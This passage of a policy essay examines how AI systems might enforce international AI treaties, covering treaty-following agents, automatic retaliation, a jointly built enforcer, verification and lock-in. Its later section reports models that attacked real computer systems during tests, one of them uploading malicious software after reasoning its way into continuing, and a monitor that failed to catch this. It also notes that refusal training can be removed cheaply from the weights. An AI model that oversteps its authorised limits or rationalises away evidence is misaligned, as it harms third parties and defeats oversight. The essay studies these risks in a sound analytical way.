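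A halt also raises the reward for cheating, because a secret project no longer competes with rivals that keep improving. If everyone else obeys the treaty, even a slow project could eventually gain a large lead. Scher and colleagues accept that governments may one day have to weigh the risk of such a project against the risk of abandoning the treaty and resuming the race.

A state that already leads would be the hardest to recruit. Scher and colleagues think that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction should persuade governments to stop, but they judged in 2025 that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough. In Aarne and Petrie's model, a leader that was almost sure to win would need to put the risk about three times as high before agreeing to stop. Scher and colleagues would use sanctions on reluctant countries, but sanctions would put little pressure on a leader that the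 others depended on.

A leading state might prefer a halt to an equal division, because it could keep running the models it had already trained. The lagging state would therefore have to accept staying behind or insist on receiving copies of those models before signing.

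## AI systems as enforcers of a treaty

If the leading state breaks an agreement to halt, cap or share AI, somebody has to act, and other governments may be too frightened or too divided to do so. AI systems might enforce the agreement instead. Rival great powers have never trusted an international body with enough force to restrain them, partly because any of them might bribe or intimidate its officials or put its own people in charge. An AI system that reliably followed fixed rules could apply them for decades, and it would have no career or family to threaten.

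Forethought discusses several versions of this idea as ways to enforce a deal between the United States and China. It is unsure whether anyone could enforce such a deal, but leans towards thinking so. Leskelä, in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, examines how advanced AI systems could make believable promises to one another, and finds serious weaknesses in every method:

| How a promise could become believable | Main weakness |
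|---|---|
| Others can read the system's design | Current methods produce systems too complex to read |
| A far more powerful arbitrator checks its intentions | Very expensive, and might still fail |
| Trusted partners vouch for it | Works only where some trust already exists |
| A simple automatic device carries out the promise | Cannot represent complicated agreements |
| A delegate with different aims acts for it | The delegate may be just as hard to read |
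| It has kept its word before | It may be waiting for higher stakes |

Reputation is especially weak when power is shifting, because a party that plans to cheat once, when the stakes are highest, behaves exactly like an honest one until then. Leskelä also warns that differences in ability make intentions easier to hide. The promises of the leading party's AI would therefore be the hardest for others to check.

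### Systems that refuse to break the treaty

In the most modest design, each state stays in charge of its own AI but trains it to refuse certain orders. Patell and Guest suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how a model should behave. The United States has already promised in the UN Charter to respect sovereignty, so this would extend that promise to its AI systems. The government could also require audits and a public procedure before anyone removed the rule, and let very few people use a model without it.

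*Treaty-Following AI* (Maas and Olasunkanmi, 2025) proposes agents that consult the text of a treaty before they act. It builds on law-following AI, which *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes as a plausibly desirable kind of AI agent.

Suppose a treaty bans the use of AI to automate AI research, and an official orders an agent to improve a training method overnight. The agent first looks for clauses that the order might breach. It then works out what those clauses could mean, using the treaty's stated purpose and any rulings by its court, and estimates the chance that the work would violate the treaty. If the parties have set the acceptable risk at 10 per cent and the agent's estimate is 30 per cent, it refuses and may suggest a lawful alternative.

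This would replace a safeguard that ordinary AI removes. Today, a government that wants to break a treaty secretly needs the help of officials, who might refuse or leak. If it needs 20 of them, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of refusing or leaking, there is only a 36 per cent chance that none will. AI agents without such rules would be much less likely to object. Maas and Olasunkanmi cite experiments in which machines complied with requests to cheat far more often than people did.

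AI is already fairly good at legal argument. Researchers anonymously entered AI-written briefs in the 2025 Jessup competition, a mock trial in international law, and the briefs received average to near-perfect scores. But each state would probably want its agents to interpret the treaty in its favour. Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest a human court that would settle disputed clauses and could also rule on hypothetical cases. A state might still divide a forbidden project among many agents, so that each one's part looked lawful.

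### What a rival would have to check

A rival would first need to know how the agents behave. The parties could test them on invented cases until both sides accepted the answers. To be 95 per cent confident that an agent fails less than once in 1,000 cases, they would need about 3,000 tests without a failure, and the tests would have to resemble the real situations. Reading the agent's written reasoning is of limited help, because it may not match how the agent reached its answer. Maas and Olasunkanmi report that when the legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis questioned AI models about international law, the models described the correct method but had not used it.

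The agents' sources could also mislead them. A Russian propaganda network has published up to 10,000 articles a day, apparently to influence AI models, and in tests leading chatbots repeated its false stories at least a third of the time. A state could similarly spread false accounts of how governments apply a treaty. The parties could limit this risk by having agents consult only an authenticated record.

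The rival would also have to know that nobody had retrained the agents. Patell and Guest note that anyone with the model weights can cheaply undo the usual training that makes a model refuse requests. Inspectors could compare a digital fingerprint of the running model with that of the approved one, since changing even one weight changes the fingerprint. But they would need either access to the leader's data centres or chips whose reports the leader could not fake.

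Even perfectly loyal agents would not help if the leader had other agents without the rule. The leader could run those in a data centre too small for satellites to spot, in a private company or in a government department that the treaty did not cover.

Finally, the rule has to survive each new generation of AI. Patell and Guest suggest that each system could help build a successor only if the successor will have the same rule. If each generation has a 95 per cent chance of passing the rule on intact, the chance that it survives ten generations is about 60 per cent. The leader could also use weapons that its AI had already helped to invent, without needing the AI's help again. To prevent that, the rule would have to cover a lot of ordinary research.

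Narrower rules are easier to check. Patell and Guest give the example of a missile that disables itself when it enters a rival's airspace. Applying that rule requires only the missile's location, whereas applying a general rule against striking first requires determining who started a war. Many nuclear weapons already have locks against unauthorised use, although these restrain individuals rather than governments. Built-in limits would reassure a rival only if they covered most of the leading state's arsenal.

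Treaty-following AI could make it harder for a few officials to break an agreement quietly. It does much less to bind a leading government that has openly decided to leave, because that government holds the weights and can retrain the model.

### Systems that retaliate

Retaliation often makes no sense once the violation has happened. Suppose A gains 10 by breaking a treaty, and B can respond by inflicting a loss of 15 on A while losing 4 itself. After the breach, B would lose 4 by retaliating and recover nothing, so A may expect B not to retaliate. Forethought suggests that each state could hand the decision to an AI system programmed to retaliate anyway. Breaking the treaty would then leave A 5 worse off. A would be deterred if it thought the system had more than a two-thirds chance of working.

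Forethought compares this to the Dead Hand, a Soviet system for launching nuclear retaliation with little human involvement, but notes that AI could respond to small breaches with small penalties. (Forethought would also let states install systems that damage their own assets after a breach, much like automatic degradation.)

A penalty must exceed what a violator gains from a breach, but if it also exceeds the damage done, a mistaken accusation can escalate. Suppose B's system wrongly blames A for an accident that did 10 units of damage to B, and does 12 units of damage to A in return. If A's system sees this as an unprovoked attack and both systems keep responding with 120 per cent of the damage they last suffered, the losses exceed 60 units per round after ten rounds. At 80 per cent, the losses shrink each round. If B loses 10 units from a breach and A gains 6, a penalty of 8 deters A without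 causing escalation. But if the breach moves 10 units from B to A, no penalty can both deter A and prevent escalation. The two systems could avoid the problem by accepting each other's justified penalties, provided they agreed on who had broken the treaty.

Here the leader must be convinced that B's system would detect a breach, that B's president could not call the system off under pressure, and that B would not quietly weaken it in the next update. Leskelä points out that the Soviet Union undermined its own system by telling outsiders little about it. Leskelä also expects threats to be harder to make credible than cooperation when the target has to help verify them, because the target can refuse to look. States would therefore do better to agree on inspections of these systems before either pulls ahead.

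AI can remove doubts about B's willingness to retaliate, but it cannot give B the means to do so. If A, the leader, improves its defences until B can inflict a loss of only 5, A still gains 5 overall by breaking the treaty, even if B's system works perfectly. A might also disable the system before it could respond.

### A jointly built enforcer

Forethought's most ambitious suggestion is for the United States and China to create an impartial military run by AI systems bound to enforce the deal. The two countries would design the systems together, then give them enough weapons and computing power to defeat a violator.

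Suppose A has 100 units of military strength and B has 60, and each transfers half to the enforcer. The enforcer then has 80, A has 50 and B has 30, so neither A nor B can defeat the enforcer alone. If AI later triples A's remaining strength to 150, A is stronger than the enforcer and B together. The enforcer would stay stronger than A if A handed over half of each gain, but A would have to agree to each transfer while becoming strong enough to refuse.

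An AI enforcer is easier to verify at the start than a state's own AI, because engineers from both countries could watch the whole training process and the system could reject any change that both governments hadn't signed. Each side would still worry that the other had hidden a flaw in it. The enforcer would also have to find any secret forces or data centres, so unknown AI systems would remain a problem.

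Upgrades would be more difficult, because the enforcer has to keep pace with the leader's AI. If the leader's engineers and models are much better, B may be unable to check the improvements they propose. If B rejects the improvements, the enforcer becomes obsolete. Leskelä sees a similar problem for an arbitrator that only checks intentions. It would need to stay far more capable than everyone it judged, and would rely on contributions from those who expected to benefit. A leader that no longer needed agreements would have little reason to contribute. As a partial answer, Leskelä suggests that the arbitrator might be needed only for a short, unstable period, after which the most valuable commitments would already be in place.

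### How well current models follow rules

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. Each model had to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. The instructions said that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic examined three of the incidents in depth:

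| Model | How it explained what it found | What affected its behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | The internet was simulated | Only unambiguous evidence to the contrary made it stop |
| Internal research model | The internet was a complete replica | It stopped on realising its mistake, but continued in most reruns |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | The target was a real company that was part of the exercise | Signs that nobody had authorised the attack made it much less likely to continue |

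Mythos 5 went furthest, uploading malicious software to a public library that most Python programmers use, and 15 systems installed it. Anthropic found that the model's reasoning favoured whatever allowed it to continue. Other copies of Mythos 5, given the same evidence without the preceding events, were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. In a later simulation of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models.

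A treaty-following AI could understand a ban on attacking other countries perfectly and still misjudge whether an attack was real. The government that operates the AI controls much of what it sees and could tell it that an attack was an exercise. Using one AI to supervise another may not solve this, because one of Anthropic's monitors read Mythos 5's reasoning and also concluded that the environment was simulated.

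The incidents are weaker evidence about how an enforcer built for the purpose would behave. They involved general-purpose models that were running without their usual security safeguards and had been assigned to hack into something. The instructions did not specify which systems were off limits. Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence and no aims beyond the assigned task. Developers could train an enforcer for a much narrower job, and the lower rates in newer models suggest that training can help.

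Anthropic saw no warning of misbehaviour this serious in its tests before release, and afterwards it could not find a single root cause, even with full access to its own models. Two rival governments would have to judge an AI enforcer before it had faced a real violation by a great power, and no test can fully reproduce one.

Outside inspection has begun on a small scale. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot study of the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Anthropic has also given METR wide access to transcripts and staff to investigate the security incidents. However, these companies chose to cooperate, which a state preparing to break a treaty would not do.

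In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. METR tentatively agreed, mainly because the models had limited abilities rather than because of their training or safeguards. An AI enforcer able to restrain a leading state would need abilities that today's models lack, so METR's main reason for agreeing would not apply to it.

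### Capture, lock-in and timing

An enforcer strong enough to restrain a great power would be very valuable to anyone who could take control of it. Forethought thinks the danger of such a takeover may be smaller with AI, because a jointly designed system's motives could in principle be tamper-proof and easy to verify. Anthropic has had difficulty explaining its own model's behaviour, which suggests that easy verification is still a long way off.

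If the developers made an enforcer impossible to alter, they could also make bad terms permanent. Patell and Guest write that many researchers consider the ability to change an AI system's goals essential for preventing accidents. The parties could allow changes by mutual consent, but the leader could then veto corrections, as it could with FlexHEG rules. Maas and Olasunkanmi's human court could revise its interpretations over time, though governments might leave if it strayed too far from what they had agreed. Forethought suggests that private deals could include a clause cancelling them if an agreed future AI model judged them unwise. A treaty could include a similar clause, but both sides would then have a strong reason to influence that model.

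The leaders who negotiate the treaty might also use it for their own benefit. If the enforcer were loyal to two presidents rather than to their countries, the presidents could divide power between themselves and rely on the enforcer to protect them from their own citizens and everyone else. Law-following AI might help by refusing illegal orders at home, as long as the law still limited the president's power. Forethought also argues that two competing systems would leave more room for comparison and exchange than a single autocrat would. That is a reasonable argument against domination by one state, but it offers little to countries left out of the deal.

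A further objection is that a leader may pull ahead before anyone has a trustworthy enforcer. Forethought accepts that the technology would be largely untested early on, and that officials might find it too strange to use. Optimists reply that governments will get used to AI as it takes over more military and economic work, and that an enforcer only has to be better than the alternative.

Suppose the enforcer of the even split in Forethought's resource-sharing example has a 50 per cent chance of failing, which would return both states to the original gamble. Each state would still value the deal as much as about 700 guaranteed units, compared with 100 for no deal. Evenly matched states could therefore sensibly accept a rather unreliable enforcer. By the time engineers can build a reliable one, one state may be too far ahead to accept an even split.
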